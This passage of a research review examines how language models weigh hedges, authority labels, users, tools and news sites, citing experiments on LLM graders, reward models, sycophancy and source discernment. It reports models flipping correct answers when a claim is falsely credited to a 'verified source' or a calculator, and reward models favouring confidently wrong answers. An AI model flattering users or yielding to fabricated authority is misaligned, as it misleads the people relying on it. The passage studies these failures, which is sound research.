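Jhang does not say whether the models moved too far or not far enough. The people who wrote the additions recorded only whether each one made the statement more or less likely, and nobody collected human probabilities for comparison. How far the models should move also depends on who *someone* is, which the prompt doesn't specify.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader gives the added sentence itself a probability of t₀ before anyone mentions it and t after hearing the report. If she would fully accept the sentence on learning it, and the report affects her view of the scene only through that sentence, then

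share of the movement she keeps = (t − t₀) / (1 − t₀).

gpt-6.1-sol kept 79 percent of its movement on average. If the added sentences had a probability of 0.5 beforehand, that would correspond to raising them to 0.89, a likelihood ratio of about 8. This might be suitable for a remark by a person at the scene. If they had a probability of 0.1, it would correspond to raising them to 0.81, a likelihood ratio of about 38, which seems far too much for a stranger's remark. The same loss of 5.4 points could therefore be about right or much too small.

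### Models that grade hedged answers

Developers often use a language model to grade whether other models' answers are correct. The grader's prompt often includes the correct answer. In that case, a hedge in the graded answer should make almost no difference, because the grader can compare the two answers directly.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with a benchmark called EMBER. GPT-4o added a strengthener, such as *I am confident that*, or a hedge, such as *I'm not sure, but*, to 2,000 answers that people had already marked right or wrong. People then checked the edited answers. The table shows how often five graders accepted correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

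| Grader | No marker | Strengthener | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

When correct answers contained a hedge, the share that GPT-4o accepted fell by 19.0 percentage points, and the share that Llama 3 8B accepted fell by 47.2 points. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and became slightly more lenient. Hedges also raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 3 8B rejected, from 46.8 percent without a marker to 87.2 percent. This was not better grading, because the model rejected hedged answers whether they were right or wrong. Markers hardly affected human graders, whose accuracy was 87.3 percent without markers, 87.3 percent with strengtheners and 87.0 percent with hedges, although each group graded only 100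 answers.

Some of the added hedges expressed more than doubt. One answer began *I cannot provide a definitive answer, but*, which a strict grader might take as declining to answer. Such wording may inflate the rejection totals, but it doesn't justify rejecting answers that start with a simple *I'm not sure*.

The effect can reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 70B, acting as the grader, chose GPT-4o's answers over those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6 percent of the time. Adding only hedges to GPT-4o's answers lowered that rate to 22.8 percent.

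Other irrelevant phrases also affect graders. According to *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), adding phrases that invoke authority or popular opinion to an otherwise identical answer could lower model graders' scores by averages of 0.79 and 1.56 points. Human ratings changed by no more than 0.3 points.

### When a hedge is a fair warning

A hedge may be useful evidence to a grader without the correct answer, because models may ordinarily hedge more often when they are wrong. EMBER added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so its hedges carried no information about correctness.

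*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedge more often when they are wrong, but not by enough to make hedges a reliable sign of error. Without being asked to express uncertainty, models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2 percent. About three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so a grader that accepted every unhedged answer would miss them.

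*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system in which hedges were more informative. The model answers separately from its own knowledge and from a document. With a Qwen model, claims from the model's own knowledge were right 79.9 percent of the time when it wrote *certainly* or *I am confident*, 41.7 percent with *likely* or *I believe*, and 28.3 percent with *possibly* or *not sure*. A reader would be right to discount this system's hedged claims heavily. However, the Qwen model used none of these words in 67 percent of its answers.

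*Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares laypeople, scientists and language models, reports that participants found scientific conclusions slightly less credible when they were worded with *might* or *the study suggests* than when they were stated as general truths. Participants also thought the hedged conclusions applied less widely, which is a sensible reading of the words.

The consequences are greatest for reward models, which score possible answers during a chatbot's training, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever scores well. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by adding *I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is* to some answers. They argue that a competent reward model should rank direct correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers.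 When the hedge was added to the correct answer, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five also scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, which could teach a chatbot to sound sure when it is wrong.

Fein and colleagues partly corrected this without retraining the reward models. Each model represents an answer internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over answers with the hedge and over the same answers without it, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along that direction from each new answer's list before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty on hedged answers in all five models. The corrected models still preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and they preferred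 hedged answers where they had ranked the unhedged ones wrongly.

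## Prompt experiments that change who is said to have made the claim

Another way to test source wording is to change only the speaker the prompt credits with a suggested answer, keeping the question and answer the same. If a model gives the suggested answer more often when it is credited to *a subject expert* than to *a student*, the label must have made the difference.

Almost all of these experiments find that models follow credible-sounding sources more often. Some researchers call this authority bias, meaning that the model's output depends on the source's title instead of the quality of the answer. But it could also be a reasonable use of evidence, since experts are right more often than students. This result alone can't distinguish the two explanations, so it matters what else each experiment measured.

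### Experts, majorities and other AI systems

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four models on multiple-choice exam questions with up to ten options, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. Each model answered every question in eleven versions, for a total of 220,000 answers. One version contained only the question. Seven added a sentence attributing the same wrong option, each to a different source, and two attributed the right option to an expert or a majority. The last added an irrelevant sentence saying that the question came from an evaluation set. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first.

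A model might have chosen the wrong option without any suggestion. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore counted only questions that the model had answered correctly in the plain version:

adoption rate = correct answers that changed to the suggested option / correct answers followed by a usable reply to the new prompt.

Across the four sources in the table below, GPT-5.4 chose the suggested option in 21.4 percent of its usable replies, but its adoption rate was only 10.1 percent. In many of the other cases, it had already been wrong. The table gives adoption rates in percent, and X stands for the wrong option.

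| | "A subject expert chose X" | "Most people who saw this question chose X" | "Another AI assistant chose X" | "A student guessed X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0 | 20.4 | 18.1 | 34.7 |

Across all four models, attributing the claim to an expert changed 41.1 percent of correct answers, while attributing it to the majority changed 12.5 percent. This is the cleanest comparison because both English sentences use *chose* and name the same option. The student sentence uses *guessed*, so the low rates for students may be partly due to the verb.

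All four models followed the expert more often than they followed another AI assistant. This could be sensible, because the models answered only 43 to 59 percent of the plain questions correctly, and another assistant might be no better and might make the same mistakes. The weak effect of *most people* is also defensible, since most people would do badly on a hard exam in a subject they had not studied.

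Models also adopted claims more often on harder questions. In English, the adoption rate was 6.6 percent on questions that the other three models had all answered correctly and 27.8 percent on those that none of them had, though the second figure rests on few questions. In the Indian languages, the rate rose from 16.1 to 44.8 percent. A careful reader should also give up a shaky answer more readily than a firm one. The questions in the Indian languages were not translations of the English ones, so the higher rates there do not show that language itself had an effect.

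Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Ravikiran and Vohra asked each question only once in its plain form and did not record the models' confidence, so they could not tell whether a model that abandoned a correct answer had known it or guessed it. They also left unusable replies out of the rate. This matters most for Claude, which gave no usable answer to 11.0 percent of the prompts with a misleading source.

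### Sources with a stated success rate

A label such as *expert* leaves the reader to guess how reliable the source is. In three of their versions, Ravikiran and Vohra stated it instead, crediting the wrong option to a source that is correct 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. The adoption rates, in percent, were:

| | Correct 20% of the time | Correct 50% of the time | Correct 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
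| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

As in the earlier example with ten answers, a reader should switch only when the source's reliability exceeds her confidence in her own answer. Gemma and Claude roughly fit this pattern, since they mostly ignored the weaker sources and often followed the strongest one. Qwen does not, because its adoption rate stayed about the same across sources. A model unsure enough to follow a source that is right one time in five should follow one that is right nine times in ten far more often. This holds whatever Qwen's confidence was, so the flat row is better evidence of a fault than any single adoption rate.

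GPT-5.4's row is harder to judge. The model looks the most robust, but it had answered only 46 percent of the plain questions correctly. It kept nine out of ten of those correct answers when the best source contradicted them, which would be justified only if it was more than 90 percent confident in nearly all of them. It may have been that confident, or it may have discounted the figure stated for the source. It could also have been ignoring good evidence.

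These rates also lack a baseline for how often a model would have switched to X for reasons unrelated to the source. Models sometimes change their answers when any part of a prompt changes. Ravikiran and Vohra could have counted how often the irrelevant sentence moved a correct answer to X, but they did not report that count. Small figures, such as Claude's 1.3 percent for another AI assistant, may therefore be only noise.

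Even that count would not show whether a model favors X simply because the prompt has just mentioned it, since the irrelevant sentence did not name an option. The sentence from the least reliable source offers a rough check because it also names X. Gemma switched only 1.3 percent of the time after that sentence, so the mention alone cannot explain why it switched 66.0 percent of the time after the expert's. For Qwen, which switched about 27 percent of the time whatever the stated reliability, the mention could explain much of the effect.

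Newer models also respond to stated reliability. Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 on the same three percentages, each in three wordings. The models adopted a wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. Using several wordings makes it less likely that one unusual sentence produced the result.

### Levels of expertise

Labels such as *expert* and *student* can differ in many ways. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, used ladders of four ranks, each within one profession. In medicine, the ranks ran from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. They also attributed endorsements of algebra answers to professors and high-school students, and endorsements of legal answers to lawyers and law students. Each endorsement was a single line without reasons, such as *A professor thinks the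 answer is B*.

Mammen and colleagues tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using endorsements of both right and wrong answers. The next table shows the change in accuracy for a version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, the model answered 54.3 percent of the questions correctly.

| Who endorsed the answer | Right answer endorsed (points) | Wrong answer endorsed (points) |
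|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Endorsements from higher-ranked sources influenced the model more, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. The model could not distinguish the two cases, so sensible trust in physicians would produce both effects. The physician's wrong endorsements also concentrated the model's probabilities on fewer answers. Mammen and colleagues rightly regard such confident errors as a safety risk, though anyone who believes a source should become more confident in what it says.

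The result for the first-year student is harder to defend, because the model became less accurate when the student endorsed the right answer. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B showed a similar pattern, losing 8.3 and 9.2 points after right endorsements and gaining 2.4 and 1.3 points after wrong ones. They seem to have treated the student's choice as evidence against the answer. A first-year student is a weak source but surely does better than chance, so the endorsement should have counted slightly in the answer's favor. Perhaps models have learned from exam-style writing that a beginner's suggestion is usually there for someone to correct. Jhang found a similar reversal with *someone said*.

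The pattern across ranks was less regular in some other models. On the algebra problems, wrong endorsements from every rank raised Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy by 11 to 19 points. A wrong answer cannot have given the model useful information, so the extra line must have changed how the model handled the question. Comparing ranks with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the plain question.

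Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. But the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters instead of letting the models write out their reasoning. Some reasoning models scored close to chance without an endorsement, for example 25.7 percent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on MedQA. The experiment therefore cannot show whether reasoning would have made them less susceptible.

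### Verified sources and self-declared experts

The largest effects come from the word *verified*. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026), eight models answered trivia questions in one short sentence, choosing between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. In the misleading version, a note before the question said that *according to the verified source* the wrong answer was correct. Asked how many chains there are in a furlong, Qwen3.5 said ten without the note and eight with it.

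| | Wrong answers without a note (%) | Correct answers flipped by the note (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1 | 44.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9 | 65.4 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2 | 82.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2 | 82.9 |
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4 | 87.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1 | 0.6 |

The note flipped about 45 to 88 percent of correct answers in seven of the eight models. Gemini almost never changed its answer, although Kumar and Chopra could interpret only about 77 percent of its replies. OLMo-3.1 chose the wrong answer more than half the time even without a note. Many of its correct answers must have been guesses, so its high flip rate is weak evidence about whether it abandons answers it knows.

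For the other models, how to interpret the result depends on how much trust *the verified source* deserves. With two options, a reader should switch if the source is more reliable than her own answer. GPT-5.4 was right 92 percent of the time without a note, so on a typical question it should switch only if the source is right more often than that. A source that someone had really verified might be that reliable, but the note does not identify the source or who verified it.

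Kumar and Chopra also varied the strength of the note for the five open-weight models. A hedged note, saying that one source suggests the answer *might* be X, flipped the fewest answers in every model, and a note citing the verified source flipped the most. Gemma gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time without a note, about 13 percent after hedged notes, 21 percent after assertive ones such as *it is strongly suggested*, and 67 percent after notes citing the verified source. Adding a note therefore had little effect when the note was hedged. The hedged and verified notes differ in both the source and the speaker's commitment, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

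The same models were usually much less responsive to a user who claimed to be an expert. Kumar and Chopra compared the verified source with a user who wrote *I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is* and then the same wrong answer. In GPT-OSS, wrong answers rose by 79.3 percentage points after the source and 20.8 after the user. In Grok, they rose by 79.6 and 0.8 points. In GPT-5.4, they rose by 34.5 points after the source but fell by 3.1 after the user. The two effects were closer in OLMo-2, Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1. The user's effect was 85 percent as large as the source's in Qwen3.5 and 75 percent as large in OLMo-3.1.

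Part of this gap comes from other differences between the prompts. The user is only *pretty sure*, while the source has been *verified*, and the user's sentence comes after the question instead of before it. To reduce these differences, Kumar and Chopra ran another test on three models, in which the prompt described the speaker as either a verified expert source or the user, then quoted the same claim. The models still favored the wrong answer more often when it came from the source, by 20.1 percentage points in Qwen3.5, 34.0 in OLMo-3.1 and 50.0 in GPT-OSS. With the earlier, less closely matched wording, the gaps were 34.8, 58.8 and 86.5 points.

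The label therefore matters even when the claim does not change. But this user has no credentials and the source is a verified expert, so models may be responding to expertise rather than to whether the claim comes from the user or a source. A test with a verified expert as the user would help separate these explanations.

The note's position also mattered. In a separate run, Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 84.9 percent of the time when the note was next to the question, 41.0 percent when the same attribution appeared in a retrieved document, and 26.8 percent when it appeared in the system message, where developers put their standing instructions. Three other models also followed the attribution less often in the document and the system message. The system message result is surprising if models give the most weight to the most privileged part of the prompt. The note's distance from the question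 may have mattered more.

### Users, bystanders and tools

A user's mistaken belief often changes a model's answer, and researchers usually explain this sycophancy as an attempt to please the user. Shapira and colleagues tested whether the user has any special influence. They used the wrong option that another model ranked as most plausible, which made the test harder than a random wrong option would. They attributed this option to the user, an unnamed third person, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources that agreed, or a lookup tool that the tested model had called.

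The four models followed the user more often than the unnamed person, and the credible sources far more often than the user. The lookup tool was among the most influential sources. A user's report that the tool had returned the answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool itself.

In another test, the user and a credible source each supported a different wrong answer in the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues also swapped the two answers, so that neither speaker always had the more plausible one. When the models changed their answers, they switched to the source's answer more often than the user's. If these changes were mainly due to sycophancy toward the user, the opposite should have happened.

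Kawada and Kellis found the same sensitivity to reported computation in arithmetic. In all nine models they tested, users were more persuasive when they introduced a number with *my calculator showed* than with *I believe the answer is*. The median gap was 17.6 percentage points, and hedged reports came between the two in eight of the nine models. The user had the same standing in the conversation each time, so the difference must come from the claim that a calculator was involved. A user can easily make that claim without having used one.

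A number returned as an actual tool result was even more persuasive. Whether the tool was called a calculator or Python made little difference. Kawada and Kellis compare this to algorithm appreciation, the finding that people sometimes give advice more weight when they think it came from an algorithm. But models do not seem to treat all machines alike. Ravikiran and Vohra's models gave *another AI assistant* far less weight than an expert, which makes sense if calculators rarely make arithmetic errors and chatbots often get exam questions wrong.

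Whether models trusted tools more than users also depended on the task. Llama-3.3-70B adopted a tool's wrong answers more often than a user's in arithmetic, but less often when writing the complementary strand of a DNA sequence.

The calculator result could be a reasonable use of evidence, but the weights Kawada and Kellis measured are harder to reconcile with that explanation. The rational weight for a model's earlier opinion is 1, but the nine models' overall weights were only 0.20 to 0.65. Measured separately, the weights were 0.30 to 0.85 when the number came from a user's sentence and 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool. Every model gave its own opinion less weight in the tool case. Gemma-4-E4B's weight there was 0.00, meaning that how plausible it had found the number beforehand had no effect.

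Under Bayes' rule, a more reliable source should move the reader further toward its answer without reducing the weight she gives her prior belief. If a source tends to make plausible mistakes, that could justify giving the prior a weight below 1. But people are more likely than calculators to make such mistakes, so this would predict lower weights on the prior when the claim comes from a user, whereas the models' weights were higher for users than for calculators.

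### Whether models change their answers to please the user

A model could agree with a user because it treats the user's belief as evidence or because agreeing is likely to win approval. To separate these explanations, Shapira and colleagues varied who would see the answer. In one version, they told the model that the user would receive its answer and could respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user could never learn it. In both versions, they told the model that its score depended only on whether the answer was correct.

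The user's wrong belief moved the models by about the same amount in the two versions. The models could have shown no difference because they ignored the instructions, so Shapira and colleagues asked them who would receive the reply and whether the user could see it. They also added a second task in which the models had to use this information. For example, a model could choose RELAY, which earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, or SAFE, which earned 0.4 points in either case. With other payoffs, SAFE was always best, which would expose a model that picked RELAY whenever the user was present.

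This is good evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to the audience, but it does not rule out approval as the original cause. If training rewarded agreement with users, a model might have learned a habit of agreeing that persists when no user is present. Telling the models that only correctness counted may also have suppressed any tendency to seek approval in both versions.

### The cost of resisting users

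If models follow users and other sources for similar reasons, making them resist users may also make them ignore good evidence. To test this, Shapira and colleagues suggested the right answer on half the questions, all of which the model had first answered wrongly. On the other half, they suggested a wrong answer to questions the model had first answered correctly.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time and the answer of a credible source, such as an expert, textbook or tool, 27 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 and 98 percent. Opus 5 does much better on the usual test of sycophancy, but it also rejected most answers from credible sources, including many that would have corrected its mistakes. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between users and credible sources, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus 5.

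These rates combine right and wrong suggestions, so they cannot show which model used the evidence better. A model that adopted every suggestion would answer half of the questions correctly, and so would one that adopted none. To do better, a model would have to accept more right suggestions than wrong ones.

The two rates might also be linked simply because a model that is more confident in its answers would accept fewer suggestions from anyone. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested changes within a single model by adding instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The models then accepted answers less often from other sources as well as from the user. The two drops were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the leading models and 0.90 for two smaller open-weight models, where the researchers also altered the models' internal activity. Setting a small number of the smaller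 models' weights to zero had a similar effect on both rates.

Instructions of this kind can also make a model less accurate on questions where no user is making a claim. One such instruction was to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim was correct. It reduced the share of answers in which Llama-3.1-8B gave way to the user from 57.4 to 21.8 percent, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 57.0 to 35.9 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same instruction reduced that share only from 51.3 to 48.3 percent and still lowered the MMLU score by 10 points.

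A developer who measured only agreement with mistaken users would have considered the instruction a success for Llama. Developers also need to test correct suggestions from reliable sources to find out whether a model has become better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones or just rejects more of both.

### Authority bias or reasonable use of evidence

Experiments that include right and wrong suggestions make it possible to ask whether following a source would pay off. Kawada and Kellis give a formula for the reliability a source must have before it improves a model's accuracy. Let A₀ be the model's accuracy without a suggestion, A₊ its accuracy after a right suggestion and A₋ its accuracy after a wrong one. Then

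break-even reliability = (A₀ − A₋) / (A₊ − A₋).

In Ravikiran and Vohra's results, the four models together were right 49.9 percent of the time after the irrelevant sentence, 84.9 percent after an expert chose the right option and 30.0 percent after an expert chose a wrong one. Expert answers would therefore raise the models' overall accuracy if the experts were right more than about 36 percent of the time (19.9/54.9), as real experts in the subject surely would be.

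The models would have been more accurate if they had followed the expert more often. With an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, their accuracy would be 0.9 × 84.9 + 0.1 × 30.0, or about 79 percent, while copying the expert every time would give 90 percent. This is the strongest argument for reading the results as reasonable use of evidence, and it shows how misleading an experiment with only wrong suggestions can be.

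The calculation assumes that the sentence *a subject expert chose X* is usually true, which it would not be if someone were trying to deceive the model. It also treats an expert's errors as random, because Ravikiran and Vohra chose the wrong options at random. Real experts tend to make plausible mistakes, and models accept these more often. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic problems, Gemma-4-31B accepted a wrong answer 65.4 percent of the time when it was the one the model was most likely to give, and 6.4 percent of the time when it was a similar one the model had never given. The true break-even reliability is therefore probably higher than 0.36.

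The effect of a suggested answer also depends on how well the model does without it. On arithmetic problems that the models almost never solved, showing them a wrong number close to the right one raised their accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 percent, presumably because it put them near the answer. On problems they usually solved, the same kind of suggestion lowered their accuracy from 76.3 to 22.4 percent. A source with a fixed reliability can therefore help a model on hard problems and harm it on easy ones, so no single level of trust is right for every question.

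Shapira and colleagues found better evidence of a fault. They measured how far a suggestion moved the probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B on questions that it had first answered correctly. When a user said something like *I believe the answer is* followed by a wrong option, the log-odds of that option rose by 5.59 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 270. With four options, a change that large would be appropriate if the user were right about 99 percent of the time. A source described as reliable, such as an expert or textbook, raised the log-odds by 6.49, so the model distinguished only slightly between such a source and a user with no stated qualifications. Some of the change may come from the model giving less weight to its earlier answer rather than more weight to the speaker, but either cause would make it too easy to persuade.

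The clearest failures occur where a model can check the answer itself. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles in which they had to set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition held. Even when such a puzzle is hard to solve, a model can check a proposed solution by going through the conditions one by one. When asked to judge wrong solutions and allowed to write out their work, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90 percent. When asked to solve the puzzles with the same solutions supplied as suggestions, the models adopted 93 to 100 percent of those they had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected every wrong solution when asked to judge it and adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzle.

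The source of the proposed solution hardly mattered. Ministral-3B adopted 99.8 percent of wrong solutions from a tool and 99.0 percent from a user. *Authority bias* is therefore a poor name for this error, because the models deferred about as readily to a speaker without authority. Nor is the error a reasonable use of evidence, since a simple check that shows an answer is wrong should outweigh even an excellent source.

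The models may have adopted wrong suggestions because they didn't check them, rather than because they checked them and ignored the result. On physics and molecular biology problems, ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of work before answering, although they could have written 4,096. Gemma-4-31B was an exception. On problems about electrical circuits and DNA sequences, it adopted 93 percent of wrong suggestions when it had to answer at once. When it could write out its work, it adopted 45 percent in the third of cases where it wrote least and 21 percent in the third where it wrote most.

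## Experiments on telling reliable sources from unreliable ones

Crediting an answer to *a subject expert* in a prompt implies that the source is credible. On the web, a model often sees only a name, such as that of a newspaper or a user account, and must infer how far to trust it. A model with source discernment would update more on a claim from a reliable newspaper than on the same claim from an unreliable one. But a model that simply favors official or familiar names could also appear discerning in some tests, so it matters whether an experiment varies a source's label or its actual record.

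### Invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used only invented facts and sources in *Whose Facts Win?*, so that models couldn't answer from prior knowledge. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a nationality, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. A model reads both descriptions as tables, each with a source in its heading, and answers a question such as *What is the date of birth of Sarah Kim?* by choosing A or B. The sources are government agencies (*Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights*), newspapers (*Melvidra News Press*), private people (*Matthew Chen*) and social media users (*@GrantedMortal7505*).

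The measure is the change in the probability of answer A when the sources appear:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources).

If a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to A without sources and 0.70 when the registry supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the registry is 0.20, or 20 points. Many models favor the table in one position, either first or second, so the researchers ran every prompt with the tables in both orders.

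Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All 13 favored a table with a source over one marked *No source available*. Each model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that preferred agencies to newspapers and newspapers to users also preferred agencies to users. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall order was government, then newspapers, then individuals. Agreement between the models' rankings averaged 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels.

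All the models also favored newspapers with a large circulation and users with many followers. To check whether the models were just responding to large numbers, the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an *Article ID*, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

These sources have no track record, so the experiment measures trust in kinds of source. Trusting a civil registry over an anonymous account about a date of birth is sensible. But the label is the only information the models get about a source, so a table falsely labeled as a registry's would get the same advantage.

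### Real news sites

A model may have learned about a real source's track record in training. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) chose 132 real news sites and measured their reliability with a score that combines several organizations' ratings. To separate the effects of popularity and reliability, they picked 22 sites for each combination of three popularity levels and two reliability levels.

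In each trial, the model first answers a numeric question, such as what Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils was in 1984. It then reads that one of the sites said the answer is some number, followed by the question *What do you think now?* The number is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. Reliable and unreliable sites are equally likely to be right, so a model that judges only the numbers would not appear to tell good sources from bad ones.

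The size of an update is the distance between the model's old and new answers. Source discernment is the rank correlation between update size and the site's reliability. It is 1 if the model always updates more for more reliable sites and 0 if update size is unrelated to reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared pairs of trials with the same question and number, and calculated how often the model updated more for the more reliable site. They counted ties as half, so chance is 50 percent.

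They ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, eight of which are in the table. Truth discernment is the correlation between the size of an update and how much closer the site's number was to the truth than the model's first answer.

| | Source discernment | Moved further for the more reliable site | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer against a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.029 | 51% | 0.16 | 56% |
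| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.019 | 51% | −0.007 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | 51% | −0.043 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | 51% | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 52% | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 51% | 0.22 | 92% |

No model's source discernment exceeded 0.06. Overall, updates correlated only weakly with a site's popularity (0.07) and even less with its reliability (0.03). Newer and larger models were generally better at keeping correct answers and resisting bad numbers, but not at distinguishing between sites. GPT-5 had the highest truth discernment of all 13 models but a lower source discernment than GPT-4o.

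The measures may understate how much the models distinguished between sites. An update on a country's national income can be billions of times larger than one on a trivia question, and this variation weakens any correlation across questions. Comparing trials with the same question avoids that problem but produces many ties, because the models kept their first answer in about 48 percent of trials. If 60 percent of pairs were ties, a score of 52 percent would mean that the model moved further for the more reliable site in 55 percent of the remaining pairs, which would still be weak discernment. These problems affect popularity as well as reliability, so they don't explain why popularity counted for more.

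A careful reader might not distinguish very sharply between these sites either. A site that publishes misleading political stories may still copy a teacher-pupil ratio correctly, and the scores do not measure reliability by subject.

The models could also have been discounting all the claims as hearsay, since the user only reports what the site said. To check this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that they had searched the web and verified the site's answer, or showed them the claim as a search result. Neither change made a significant difference.

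In a survey of American chatbot users, 96 percent agreed that chatbots should update more for reliable sources, and 84 percent agreed that a chatbot with a correct answer should not change it when a source disagrees. The second principle is harder to defend as a standard of reasoning, because a model that is unsure of its answer should defer to a very reliable source even if the answer happens to be correct.

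### Why one experiment finds a clear ranking and the other almost none

Both experiments included Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which ranked the invented sources consistently but barely distinguished between real news sites. The age of the models is therefore not the main reason for the different results.

A more likely reason is that the invented names, such as *Civil Registry* and *@GrantedMortal7505*, show what kind of source each one is. All 132 real sites are news sites, so they would all belong to the newspaper level of the ranking, and a model has to remember something about each site to tell them apart. Popularity was also easier to see in the experiment with invented sources, because the prompt stated the circulation or the number of followers.

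The tasks also differ. With invented entities, the model has no prior answer and chooses between two equally plausible values with both sources in view, so a slight preference for one source can show up in the probabilities. With numeric revision, the model has already given a number, sees only one source, and may treat the new number as implausible whoever reported it. It also has to write a new number, so a small shift in its probabilities may not change its answer.

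The results also conflict less than they seem to, because a ranking can be consistent even when the preferences behind it are small. Gemma-3-4B preferred government agencies to social media users by only 3.4 points. All 13 models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested had source discernment above zero, so they leaned toward reliable sites, but only very slightly. An experiment that put real news sites into the forced-choice task, or invented agencies and users into the numeric one, could show how much each difference matters.

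### Recognizing the better source without using it

A model might fail to distinguish between sites because it hasn't learned which are reliable, or because it has learned this but doesn't apply it. In one version of the numeric experiment, the models had to rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before revising their answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' actual scores, so they had learned a moderate amount about the sites' reliability. Their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.089 with the actual scores.

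The models therefore seem to have misjudged some sites and only partly followed their own judgments. The figure of 0.46 may overstate how closely they followed them, because the models had already seen the claim when they rated the site. An implausible number could have led a model to give the site a low rating and also to make a small update, without the rating affecting the update.

Models' stated preferences between sources can also differ from their choices. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 pairs of source types. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference favored the same source as the model's choices between tables but was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, it favored the other source. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favored young people's tables over old people's but named old people as more credible.

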